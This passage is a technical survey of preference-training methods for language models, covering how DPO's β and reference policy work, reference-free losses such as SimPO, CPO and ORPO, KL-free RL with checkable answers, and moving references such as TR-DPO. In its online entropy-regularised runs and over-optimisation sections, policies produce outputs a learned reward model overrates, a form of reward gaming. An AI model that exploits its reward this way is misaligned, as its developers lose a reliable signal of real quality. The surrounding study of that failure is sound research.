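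### A different β for each pair

A single β gives the same KL weight to a pair of responses that differ by an obvious factual error and a pair that differ slightly in style. A method by He and colleagues gives each pair its own β, between 0.03 and 0.3. Before training, other language models estimate the size of the difference between the two responses and provide a confidence score for the label. The product of the two estimates sets β, which is highest when both the difference and the confidence are high.

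Giving pairs different values of β has a different effect from giving them different weights in the loss. A weight multiplies a pair's gradient by the same number at every margin, whereas β also changes the margin at which the gradient fades. He et al. prove that no fixed set of weights can reproduce the effect of unequal values of β.

He and colleagues describe a larger β as stronger enforcement, which is true only at first. Suppose one pair has β = 0.3 and another has β = 0.03. At a margin of h = 0, the β = 0.3 pair has ten times the gradient weight of the other, and Adam can't remove a difference between pairs in the same batch. But the β = 0.3 pair also saturates sooner, and above a margin of about 10 nats it has the smaller weight. It reaches a fitted probability of 0.95 at a margin of 9.8 nats, while the β = 0.03 pair needs 98. In a long run, the policy could therefore move further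 on the doubtful pairs, which have the smaller β, than on the clear ones, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues intend.

They tested the method on four instruction-tuned models, with UltraFeedback as the training data. For ordinary DPO, they tried β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept the best, which was not the same for every model. A control assigned each pair a random β from the same range as their method. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

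| Model | Before DPO | Best single β | Random β per pair | Best annotated β per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 7.45 | 6.02 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 41.08 | 39.35 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | 32.57 | Not reported | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 |

The annotations carry some information, since they beat random values on all three models where the two were compared, but they don't clearly beat a well-chosen single β. The last column shows the best of at least nine ways of producing the annotations, selected by score on the same benchmark, while ordinary DPO was tried with only three values of β. All three were 0.1 or higher, and Liu and colleagues' models did best below 0.1.

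## What happens when the reference policy is removed

Lowering β weakens the pull towards the reference policy, but setting β to zero in the DPO loss stops training altogether. The loss becomes −log σ(0) = log 2 for every policy, so its gradient is zero and the model stays where it started. A paper that reports the effect of "removing the KL" must have made some other change. Write d for the policy's own log-odds of y_w over y_l, as before. The phrase can refer to any of these changes:

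| Change | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let β shrink towards 0 in the regularised objective | Expected reward, with the reference breaking ties | Only the highest-reward responses, in the reference's proportions |
| Set β = 0 in the DPO loss | The constant log 2 | No learning |
| Delete π_ref from the DPO log-ratios | −log σ(βd) | Learning continues under a different regulariser |
| Drop the KL term from reinforcement learning | Expected reward alone | Many optimal policies, if several responses tie for the highest reward |

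Only deleting π_ref from the log-ratios gives a reference-free version of DPO.

### An entropy bonus in place of the reference

Liu and colleagues prove that the reference-free loss has a regularised objective of its own, with an entropy bonus where the KL penalty used to be:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

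The proof follows the DPO derivation, except that the optimal policy is now proportional to exp(r(x,y)/β), without the factor π_ref. The same steps then give σ(βd) as the probability that annotators prefer y_w, and −log σ(βd) as the loss.

Removing the reference policy from DPO is the same as using a uniform reference. Suppose there are N possible responses up to some maximum length, and π_ref gives each a probability of 1/N. Then KL(π‖π_ref) = log N − H(π), so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant. The objective therefore still has a KL penalty, but it pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution instead of the original reference.

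A uniform distribution over strings of tokens is a very poor reference. With an ordinary reference, the penalty has two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Deleting the reference keeps the entropy bonus but drops the term favouring responses that are probable under the reference. A fluent response of 100 tokens might have a reference log-probability of −100, while random strings of the same length from a 50,000-token vocabulary average −1,082 or lower. At β = 0.1, the dropped term gave the fluent response an advantage of about 98 units of reward.

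Without the reference policy, the reward alone has to rule out nonsense. Suppose that e³⁰⁰ of the e¹⁰⁸² possible strings are sensible. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces mostly sensible text only if the reward for sensible text is more than 78 units higher than the reward for nonsense. Xiao and colleagues' entropy-regularised run produced degenerate text, which suggests a learned reward model may not provide a gap that large.

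Training on stored pairs is less prone to this problem. Even with the reference removed from the loss, the policy still starts with the reference's weights, which are those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The loss also compares only the stored responses, so it never directly rewards random strings.

### How the updates change

Removing the reference changes the size of the DPO update for a single pair but not its direction. The weight on the pair changes from σ(−βh) to σ(−βd). DPO starts with a weight of 1/2 on every pair. Without the reference, the starting weight depends on how the initial model ranks the two responses. At β = 0.1, it is 0.05 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 30 nats and 0.95 for one that it ranks wrongly by 30 nats.

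The two losses also stop pushing at different points. This table gives the number of nats by which the log-odds must rise before the fitted preference reaches 0.95:

| Log-odds of y_w over y_l at the start | DPO, β = 0.1 | Reference-free, β = 0.1 | Reference-free, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 29 | 29 | 0.03 |
| −30 | 29 | 59 | 30 |

Without the reference policy, the loss requires the largest change on pairs that the initial model ranks wrongly, whereas DPO requires the same change on every pair. Often the ranking is wrong only because the preferred response is longer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that a loss on total log-probabilities must then inflate the probabilities of long sequences, which increases the risk of degeneration.

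### The comparison on Mistral-7B

Liu and colleagues tested the deletion with the same model, data and training recipe as in their sweep over β. They also tried a loss that uses the supervised fine-tuned model's probability for the response without the prompt, π_LM(y), as the reference. For each loss they report the value of β that worked best:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 score | Policy ranking accuracy | Average length | Best β |
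|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57 | 0.435 | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 0.605 | 359 | 0.01 |
| Reference-free | 12.84 | 0.697 | 745 | 100 |
| Reference ignores the prompt | 13.63 | 0.602 | 389 | 0.01 |

The reference-free loss clearly improved on the starting model, so DPO-style training can work without a reference. It also ranked more pairs correctly than DPO, as expected, since it works directly on the policy's own log-odds. But its responses were twice as long as DPO's, and its length-corrected score was 3.4 points lower. At the usual β of 0.1, DPO scored 14.03, only 1.2 points above the reference-free loss, so much of DPO's lead depends on tuning β.

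The best β for the reference-free loss was 100, which is 10,000 times DPO's. The table of required changes provides one explanation. At this β, the loss has almost no gradient on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and its gradient on the other pairs falls to nearly zero almost as soon as their order flips. A large β therefore limits how far the policy moves from its initial weights, although the loss doesn't refer to them. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. Their explanation is less simple, and it seems unlikely if it means that the policy was approaching the optimum of the entropy-regularised objective, because at β = 100 that optimum would be almost random text.

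With the prompt-free reference, responses averaged 389 tokens, close to DPO's 359. This suggests that a reference can provide much of the control over length without any information about the question. A plausible reason is that π_LM(y) also falls as a response gets longer, so subtracting its logarithm cancels much of the effect of length.

Liu and colleagues also compared the log-probability that each model gave the end-of-response token after preferred and rejected responses. The reference-free loss produced more extreme log-probabilities than DPO but a smaller difference between the two cases, so it seems to have taught the model to keep writing in general more than to recognise when an answer was complete. These measurements are averages over several values of β, so they don't describe the best models specifically.

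In one of the sample outputs, the reference-free model gives a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The text is fluent and not degenerate, but it is excessively long, listing six kinds of topping among the ingredients and then six ways to combine them in the last step.

### The repeated words in the original DPO paper

Liu and colleagues cite the original DPO paper for the claim that eliminating the dependence on the reference can cause degeneration. In that paper, Rafailov and colleagues did observe severe degeneration, but they had removed something else. The degeneration occurred in a baseline called unlikelihood, which maximises log π(y_w|x) and minimises log π(y_l|x). When asked to summarise Reddit posts, it wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until the output ended. They left this baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses were mostly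 meaningless.

The unlikelihood objective contains no reference policy, but adding one would not have helped. When its two terms have equal weight, the objective maximises d, the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Subtracting the reference's log-odds turns d into h, which differs from d only by a constant for each pair, so the gradient is the same. The objective lacked the sigmoid factor σ(−βh), which reduces a pair's weight as its margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues blame the missing weight and "unconstrained likelihood minimization".

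The weight makes a large difference over a long run. Suppose gradient descent could adjust h directly at β = 0.1. After 10,000 units of training time, the DPO loss would raise h to about 46 nats. With the weight fixed at its starting value of 1/2, h would reach 500 nats. A preferred response's log-probability can't rise above zero, so nearly all of a 500-nat margin has to come from making rejected responses less probable. Those responses are mostly ordinary English, and lowering their probability without limit is likely to damage the model's ability to write it.

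DPO approaches the same unweighted objective when β is very small. When the margin h is well below 1/β, the loss is close to log 2 − βh/2, which is linear in h, and Adam largely removes the factor β from the updates. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' Tulu-2-7B model degenerated at β = 0.005 even though the reference was still in the loss.

### Length normalisation and a target margin in SimPO

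Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues introduced, is among the best-known methods without a reference. It replaces each response's total log-probability with the average per token, a(y) = log π_θ(y|x)/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. It also subtracts a fixed margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

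Averaging the log-probability over a response's tokens removes the largest effect of length on the reference-free loss, because a response no longer scores lower simply for having more tokens. Meng and colleagues report that without averaging, the model tends to generate longer, lower-quality text.

SimPO replaces part of what the reference does with a fixed margin, γ. DPO's loss for each pair is −log σ(βd − βd_ref), where d is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and d_ref is the same difference under the reference. The reference therefore effectively sets a different margin, βd_ref, for each pair. Deleting the reference sets all these margins to zero, and SimPO sets them all to γ. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes γ as a fixed substitute for the adaptive margin that the reference provides.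 In Meng and colleagues' experiments, increasing γ improved the generated text at first and then made it worse.

Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from the entropy-regularised objective, but they add length normalisation and the margin afterwards as practical modifications. The normalisation can in fact come almost entirely from the objective. If the bonus is the average of −log π(y|x)/|y| rather than −log π(y|x), the optimal policy satisfies

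$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log\pi^*(y|x)+1\big)+\lambda(x)$$

where λ(x) depends only on the prompt. The reward gap is then SimPO's difference in averages plus β(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). At β = 2, with responses of 200 and 300 tokens, the extra term is only 0.003.

The margin γ is harder to justify as part of a model of annotators. With γ = 1 and equal averages, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of winning, but the two chances should add up to 100%. It is better to think of γ as a setting that keeps the gradient large for longer.

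SimPO's loss does little to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the sigmoid in the loss reaches 0.95 when the preferred response's average log-probability is 1.97 nats per token higher than the rejected one's. For two 200-token responses, the total log-probabilities then differ by 394 nats.

SimPO has no reference policy, but Meng and colleagues report that its KL divergence from the initial model is low in practice. They attribute this to a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many domains and tasks, and the robustness of language models when learning from new data. The low divergence therefore depends on how developers train the model, and a higher learning rate or a narrower dataset could increase it.

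### Likelihood terms in CPO and ORPO

Other reference-free methods add a term that makes the model imitate preferred responses. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a 2024 method for machine translation, adds it to the plain reference-free loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta d)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The first term depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it can improve even when both probabilities fall. The likelihood term pushes up the preferred response's probability. Averaged over the dataset, the likelihood term equals the forward KL from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy, apart from a constant, so the preferred responses in effect become a new reference.

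This has a different effect from the reverse KL. In the earlier three-response example, adding a small reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss left almost a third of the probability on y₃, the response that nobody had compared. Adding the likelihood term instead leaves y₃ with no probability. It prevents the policy from moving towards unseen responses but would also eliminate good answers that happen to be missing from the data. (A real network generalises between responses, so the effect would be less extreme.)

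The likelihood term can easily dominate the loss. It contributes the gradient of log π(y_w|x) with weight λ, while the preference term contributes the same gradient with weight βσ(−βd), which is never more than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the likelihood term's weight is at least ten times the preference term's.

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), also from 2024, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, exp(log π_θ(y|x)/|y|). The loss is

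$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary supervised learning, and the second raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If p(y_l) is 0.4, p(y_w) would have to be about 0.93 for the sigmoid to reach 0.95, which is unrealistic for varied text. The preference term therefore rarely saturates, so the supervised term and the size of λ have to limit its effect.

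### Benchmark results for the reference-free methods

Meng and colleagues compared these losses on two versions of Mistral-7B. The base version was a pretrained model that they fine-tuned on chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned version, they sampled five responses to each prompt from the model itself and used a separate ranking model to choose the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard:

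| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO beat DPO in every column, so a reference policy isn't necessary for good results on these benchmarks. CPO and ORPO beat DPO only on Arena-Hard with the instruction-tuned model. CPO's score there may partly reflect response length, because Arena-Hard's ordinary win rate doesn't correct for it. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's uncorrected win rate for the same model was 28.8%, five points above its length-corrected win rate.

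SimPO's 21.5 on the base model is also much higher than the 12.84 that Liu and colleagues got from the plain reference-free loss with a similar starting model. Length normalisation and the margin probably account for much of the difference, but the two groups ran their experiments separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these changes.

Rankings like these are sensitive to tuning, which Meng and colleagues describe as crucial for every method they tested. ORPO's score of 14.7 is higher than that of the published Zephyr model, which used DPO at β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 that Liu and colleagues obtained by reducing β to 0.01. SimPO's lead over DPO also varies between studies. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO, whereas Yang and colleagues found a lead of only 0.8 points in their 2026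 experiments.

### An entropy bonus with fresh samples

If SimPO is close to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus might also be able to replace the KL penalty in online training. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The policy generated new summaries throughout training, and a learned reward model scored them. One group of runs subtracted the usual KL penalty from the score, while the other added an entropy bonus divided by length. Both groups used the same optimiser and added the regulariser to the reward in the same way. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset.

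At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL-penalised runs were stable, but the entropy-regularised runs over-optimised quickly at every model size and every weight on the entropy bonus. Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and none of its entropy-regularised runs beat the starting model.

The entropy bonus doesn't seem to explain the stable runs either. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but it did about as well with the entropy weight set to zero. The bonus shrank during training in stable runs and grew in over-optimised ones. The growth might be only a symptom of over-optimisation, since text also becomes less predictable as it loses coherence. Çağatan and Akgün describe the link as correlational. They also ran each setting with only one random seed, so the odd result for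 the middle-sized model could be chance.

They suggest that SimPO avoids this problem because its fixed dataset and target margin act as implicit regularisation. The dataset seems more important. An online policy can find new responses that the reward model overrates and receive a higher reward for producing more of them. An offline loss never scores new responses, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for finding such errors, although training can still make unseen responses more likely by accident.

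### Degenerate text, lost diversity and unseen responses

The evidence for each of these failures is different, though papers often call them all "collapse". Rafailov and colleagues' baseline produced degenerate text, in the form of repeated words, because its loss kept changing the policy's probabilities however far they had already moved. Xiao and colleagues' entropy-regularised run also produced degenerate text, and the missing reference is a more likely cause there. Liu and colleagues' best reference-free model wrote fluently, so removing π_ref from an offline loss need not cause degenerate text.

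The theory gives no reason to expect that removing the reference policy will reduce diversity. The collapse theorem that Raheja and Pochhi present applies to maximising reward alone, although their introduction attributes mode collapse to "overly strong KL penalties". The reference-free DPO loss is derived from an objective that still includes an entropy bonus, and its exact optimum gives equally good responses equal probability. Training on finite data may not preserve this evenness, and win rates cannot show whether it does, because a model that gives the same good answer every time can still score well.

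Probability can shift to unseen responses even when the reference is kept. Razin and colleagues observed this under ordinary DPO, when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable. Deleting π_ref changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction, so the shared parameters and missing comparisons that allow this shift remain. The closest evidence that removing the reference can make the shift worse comes from the entropy-regularised online runs, where the policies kept producing summaries that the reward model scored highly and the judge did not. Because those runs rewarded new responses directly, the result may not apply to offline training.

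### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often train with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. They frequently drop the KL penalty. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, tested three KL weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with these results for Pass@1, the percentage of problems that the model solves in a single attempt:

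| KL weight | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GaoKao 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 11.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 10.0 | 60.1 |

The model trained without a KL penalty scored highest on all five benchmarks, but the differences are small and each set of five scores comes from a single trained model. Xu and colleagues also found that performance fell noticeably when they trained without the penalty for hundreds of steps, so removing it was harmless only in shorter runs.

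Xu and colleagues' result may not apply to algorithms other than the one they used, Asymmetric Group Policy Optimization (AGPO). For each problem, the model generates eight answers, each rewarded +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. AGPO then penalises wrong answers much more strongly than it reinforces correct ones. If half of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets an update weight of about +0.45 and each wrong one −1.45. If all eight are correct, the weights are zero. Xu and colleagues argue that suppressing errors this way reduces the need for a KL penalty, and that the standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, depend on the penalty more.

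Fresh samples also make the penalty less necessary than in DPO. If the policy in the three-response example moved 99% of its probability to y₃, the DPO loss on the stored pair wouldn't change. In online training, nearly every new sample would then be y₃, and if y₃ were wrong, the checker would mark it wrong and the next update would make it less probable.

Training on fresh samples doesn't by itself replace the reference policy, as Çağatan and Akgün's online runs show. Their reward model could be wrong about unusual summaries, and the KL penalty helped keep the policy near summaries that the reward model scored reliably. A checker for mathematical answers, by contrast, is about as accurate on responses far from the reference as on typical ones. But it checks only the final answer, so it may miss other changes, such as unreadable working.

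Other limits on training remain when the KL term is dropped. AGPO, like PPO and GRPO, clips the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the sample. This removes the incentive for large changes in a single round of updates. The policy that generates the samples is itself updated each round, so clipping slows the policy's drift but doesn't pull it back to where it started.

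A KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve diversity in this kind of training either. On MATH, the base model solved 96.7% of problems at least once in 256 attempts. After training with small KL penalties, PPO solved 94.8% and GRPO 94.7%, even though both had become much better at solving problems on the first attempt. AGPO solved 96.6% without a penalty and 96.0% or 96.3% with one, so its advantage in diversity probably comes from how it weights correct and incorrect answers.

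## Moving or replacing the reference policy

Developers can loosen the constraint that the reference policy imposes without removing the reference from the loss. They can update the reference to follow the policy during training, or use a different model as the reference from the start. Either way, the loss no longer compares the policy with the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began.

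### Repeated rounds with a known reward

Suppose a developer solves the regularised objective exactly, makes the solution the new reference, and solves the objective again with the same reward and β. If π_k is the policy after k rounds, each round reweights the policy before it:

$$\pi_k(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_{k-1}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first round starts from π_ref. Every round contributes another factor of exp(r/β), and the normalising constants combine into one, so after K rounds

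$$\pi_K(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

K rounds with KL weight β, replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round, have the same optimum as a single round with weight β/K. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.01. If β changes between rounds, the reciprocals add up. A round at 0.01 followed by a round at 1 is equivalent to one round at 1/(100 + 1), or about 0.0099.

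Take the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1. At β = 2, repeated rounds give:

| Rounds | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL from previous policy | KL from original reference | Equivalent single β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.249 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 0.015 | 0.328 | 0.5 |
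| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.000007 | 0.693 | 0.1 |

No round moves the policy more than 0.030 nats from the one before, but its KL divergence from the original reference keeps growing, faster than the sum of the steps. The first four steps add up to 0.092 nats, but after them the policy is 0.328 nats from the original reference. For small moves, KL behaves like a squared distance, so twice as many steps in the same direction produce about four times the divergence.

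The original reference's other effects, on ties and on responses it never gives, survive any number of rounds. Only the limit on distance disappears.

### Mirror descent and trust regions

Each of these rounds is a step of mirror descent, which repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. Here the distance is KL and the step size is 1/β. Expected reward is already linear in the response probabilities, so K small steps reach the same policy as one large step. Small steps help when the objective changes between rounds, for example because annotators judge new responses after each one.

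Trust-region methods are similar but use a hard limit instead of a penalty. In each round, they choose the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the current one, then start the next round from that policy. They limit the distance because estimates made from the current policy's samples become unreliable for policies far from it. Penalties and limits are equivalent in that solving one penalised round exactly at a given β also gives the best policy within some KL limit.

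Unlike a trust region, the DPO loss doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the reference, even within one round. When every label on a pair agrees, the round has no finite optimum to use as the next reference.

With mixed labels, each round is well defined, but repeated rounds count the same evidence more than once. If 75% of annotators prefer y_w to y_l, each exact round of DPO at β = 0.1 adds 11 nats to the log-odds of y_w over y_l, which correctly fits the 75% relative to that round's reference. After ten rounds, the log-odds have risen by 110 nats. Measured against the original reference at the same β, that increase implies a 99.998% preference for y_w.

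### TR-DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference during a single DPO run. They call the method Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) and update the reference in one of two ways:

- A soft update mixes the two models' weights, replacing the reference's with α times the policy's plus 1 − α times its own.
- A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

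They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, for one epoch at β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared the results with ordinary DPO's on 500 test prompts per task. The remaining comparisons were ties:

| Model | Update | Dialogue, win / lose | Summaries, win / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4% / 32.4% | 46.4% / 41.8% |
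| Pythia 2.8B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.8% / 36.8% | 47.4% / 42.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 35.0% / 40.6% | 40.0% / 47.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.6% / 37.4% | 49.4% / 41.0% |
| Pythia 12B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 40.0% / 36.0% | 43.8% / 45.0% |
| Pythia 12B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.4% / 34.2% | 42.0% / 45.6% |

TR-DPO won eight of the twelve comparisons. The standard error of the gap between wins and losses is about 4 points, so most of these differences could be noise. Gorbatovski and colleagues also chose α and τ on the smallest model, the only one that improved in all four of its comparisons.

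The gains on Llama-3-8B were larger. The model built from the base version had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates (α = 0.8) and 27.7% with hard updates (τ = 32). The instruction-tuned version scored 40.3%, 43.5% and 42.8% respectively. With IPO, the first model's score rose from 14.4% to 29.5% with soft updates and 28.1% with hard updates. The DPO and IPO scores come from Meng and colleagues, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated. The chosen α and τ were the best of several values tried for TR-DPO on this benchmark, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

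The results for soft updates don't fit the paper's description of the method, in which the reference is updated at every training step. With α = 0.1, the reference would then lag about 9 steps behind the policy on average, which is between the average lags for hard updates every 16 and every 32 steps. Both hard-update settings scored above 26% on AlpacaEval 2, but α = 0.1 scored 17.2%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Perhaps the code mixes the weights less often than the paper implies.

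Very frequent updates did cause problems. Training became unstable with α = 0.9 or τ below 16, and in the dialogue task the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% at τ = 64. The K-round formula gives one reason. The run at τ = 64 had about 1,256 steps, or 20 rounds, which would be equivalent to β = 0.0025 if every round reached its optimum.

Another reason is that each reset returns h to zero and every pair's weight in the gradient to 1/2, however well the policy has already learned the pair. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that frequent updates make the weights more equal. If the reference is reset at every step, DPO becomes the unweighted objective that made Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline repeat words.

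### Whether a moving reference reduces over-optimisation

Gorbatovski and colleagues claim that TR-DPO reduces over-optimisation. They mean that the policy's quality starts to fall at a larger KL divergence from the original model than under ordinary DPO, and is higher at the same divergence. They don't mean that the policy stays closer to the original model.

Under the K-round formula, updating the reference policy does not improve quality at a given KL. Repeated exact rounds and a single round with a smaller β both produce policies of the form π_ref exp(λr)/Z. Two such policies with the same KL from π_ref are normally identical, even if the reward r is wrong. Any difference in quality at equal KL must therefore come from the finite data or the path that training takes.

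The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and TR-DPO at several values of β, and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL, the two methods scored about the same. As KL grew, DPO's scores fell earlier than TR-DPO's and peaked lower. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not reproduce TR-DPO's scores.

TR-DPO at β = 0.03 and DPO at β = 0.01 ended at the same KL, as the formula predicts. With a hard update every 512 steps, the TR-DPO run had two resets and therefore three rounds, and three exact rounds at 0.03 are equivalent to one at 0.01. The match may be partly luck, because the last round was short and any of the rounds may have stopped before reaching its optimum. The formula also doesn't explain why TR-DPO's ratings were clearly better.

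Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the DPO loss flattens as margins grow. If the stored responses are losing probability when this happens, training may be too weak to reverse the decline. Resetting the reference policy makes the loss steep again. They illustrate this with a tiny recurrent network that can produce nine sequences, trained on one preference pair. Over 100 random seeds, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, while TR-DPO moved it to the preferred sequence.

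This example supports the idea that training stalls, but not that it needs a new reference. The reference affects only the size of a single pair's gradient, so with very small gradient steps DPO and TR-DPO would follow the same path, and TR-DPO would get further along it. A lower β would also get further, and Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents the flattening too. On a real dataset, the reference changes the relative weights of different pairs, so the paths can differ.

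They also found that both preferred and rejected responses kept more probability under TR-DPO than under DPO at the same KL, and inferred that less probability had moved to text outside the data. The first finding shows less likelihood displacement. The inference is weaker, because the average log-probabilities of these responses were between about −125 and −215, so text outside the data had almost all the probability under both methods. The measurement also doesn't show whether that text was good or bad.

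### New responses and new references

Iterative DPO usually changes the data along with the reference. In each round, developers sample responses from the current policy, have people or another model label them, and train with the current policy as both the starting point and the reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that several game-theoretic methods from 2024 also move the reference this way, but need fresh samples.

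With new labels, each round does more than repeat the last. If the labels in round k imply a reward r_k and each round is solved exactly, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref exp((r₁ + … + r_K)/β). A single round that uses the average of the K rewards and replaces β with β/K has the same optimum. Averaging partly cancels errors that vary from round to round, but not errors that the same labelling model repeats each time, and these have more influence as the effective β shrinks. New responses also improve coverage.

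An improvement under iterative DPO could therefore come from the new responses, the labelling model or the new reference. Zhang attributed much of it to the labelling model in the experiments described earlier. Two other experiments change only the reference.

Liu and colleagues took their best DPO-trained Mistral-7B, which had used β = 0.01, and made it the reference for a second run. This run started again from the supervised fine-tuned model and used the same pairs. The reference scored 16.24 on AlpacaEval 2. The new model scored 16.75 at β = 1.0 and between 14.80 and 15.20 at the other four values of β. The half-point gain is well within the benchmark's noise. In theory, there is little reason to expect a larger gain, because a round at β = 0.01 followed by one at β = 1.0 has almost the same optimum as the first round alone.

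Pan and colleagues used the same design and found a clearer benefit. Their method, Pre-DPO, trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then goes back to the initial model and trains it with DPO on the same data, using the model from the first round as the reference. They tested it on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with the first round, it raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points and win rates on Arena-Hard by 2.6. They had searched for the best β and learning rate in the first round, so a smaller effective β isn't an obvious explanation for the gains.

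Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to how the new reference weights the pairs. In Pre-DPO, a pair's starting weight is σ(βm) instead of the usual 1/2, where m is the margin that the first round achieved on that pair. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.95 for a pair whose margin rose by 30 nats and 0.27 for one whose margin fell by 10. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run could learn and less to pairs that conflicted with the rest of the data and may in some cases be mislabelled.

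These experiments show that a new reference can help without new data, but they don't measure how much new data would add. Measuring that would require another group of runs that keep the old reference and train on fresh responses labelled in the same way.

### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues also tried references that were better than anything DPO had produced from their starting models. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has the same base model as their Mistral-7B and scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2. The other was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The policies started from the usual fine-tuned models, with these results:

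| β | Mistral-7B, Mistral reference | Mistral-7B, Llama-3 reference | Tulu-2-7B, Mistral reference | Tulu-2-7B, Llama-3 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 | 13.29 | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1.0 | 20.25 | 9.59 | 7.85 | 11.17 |
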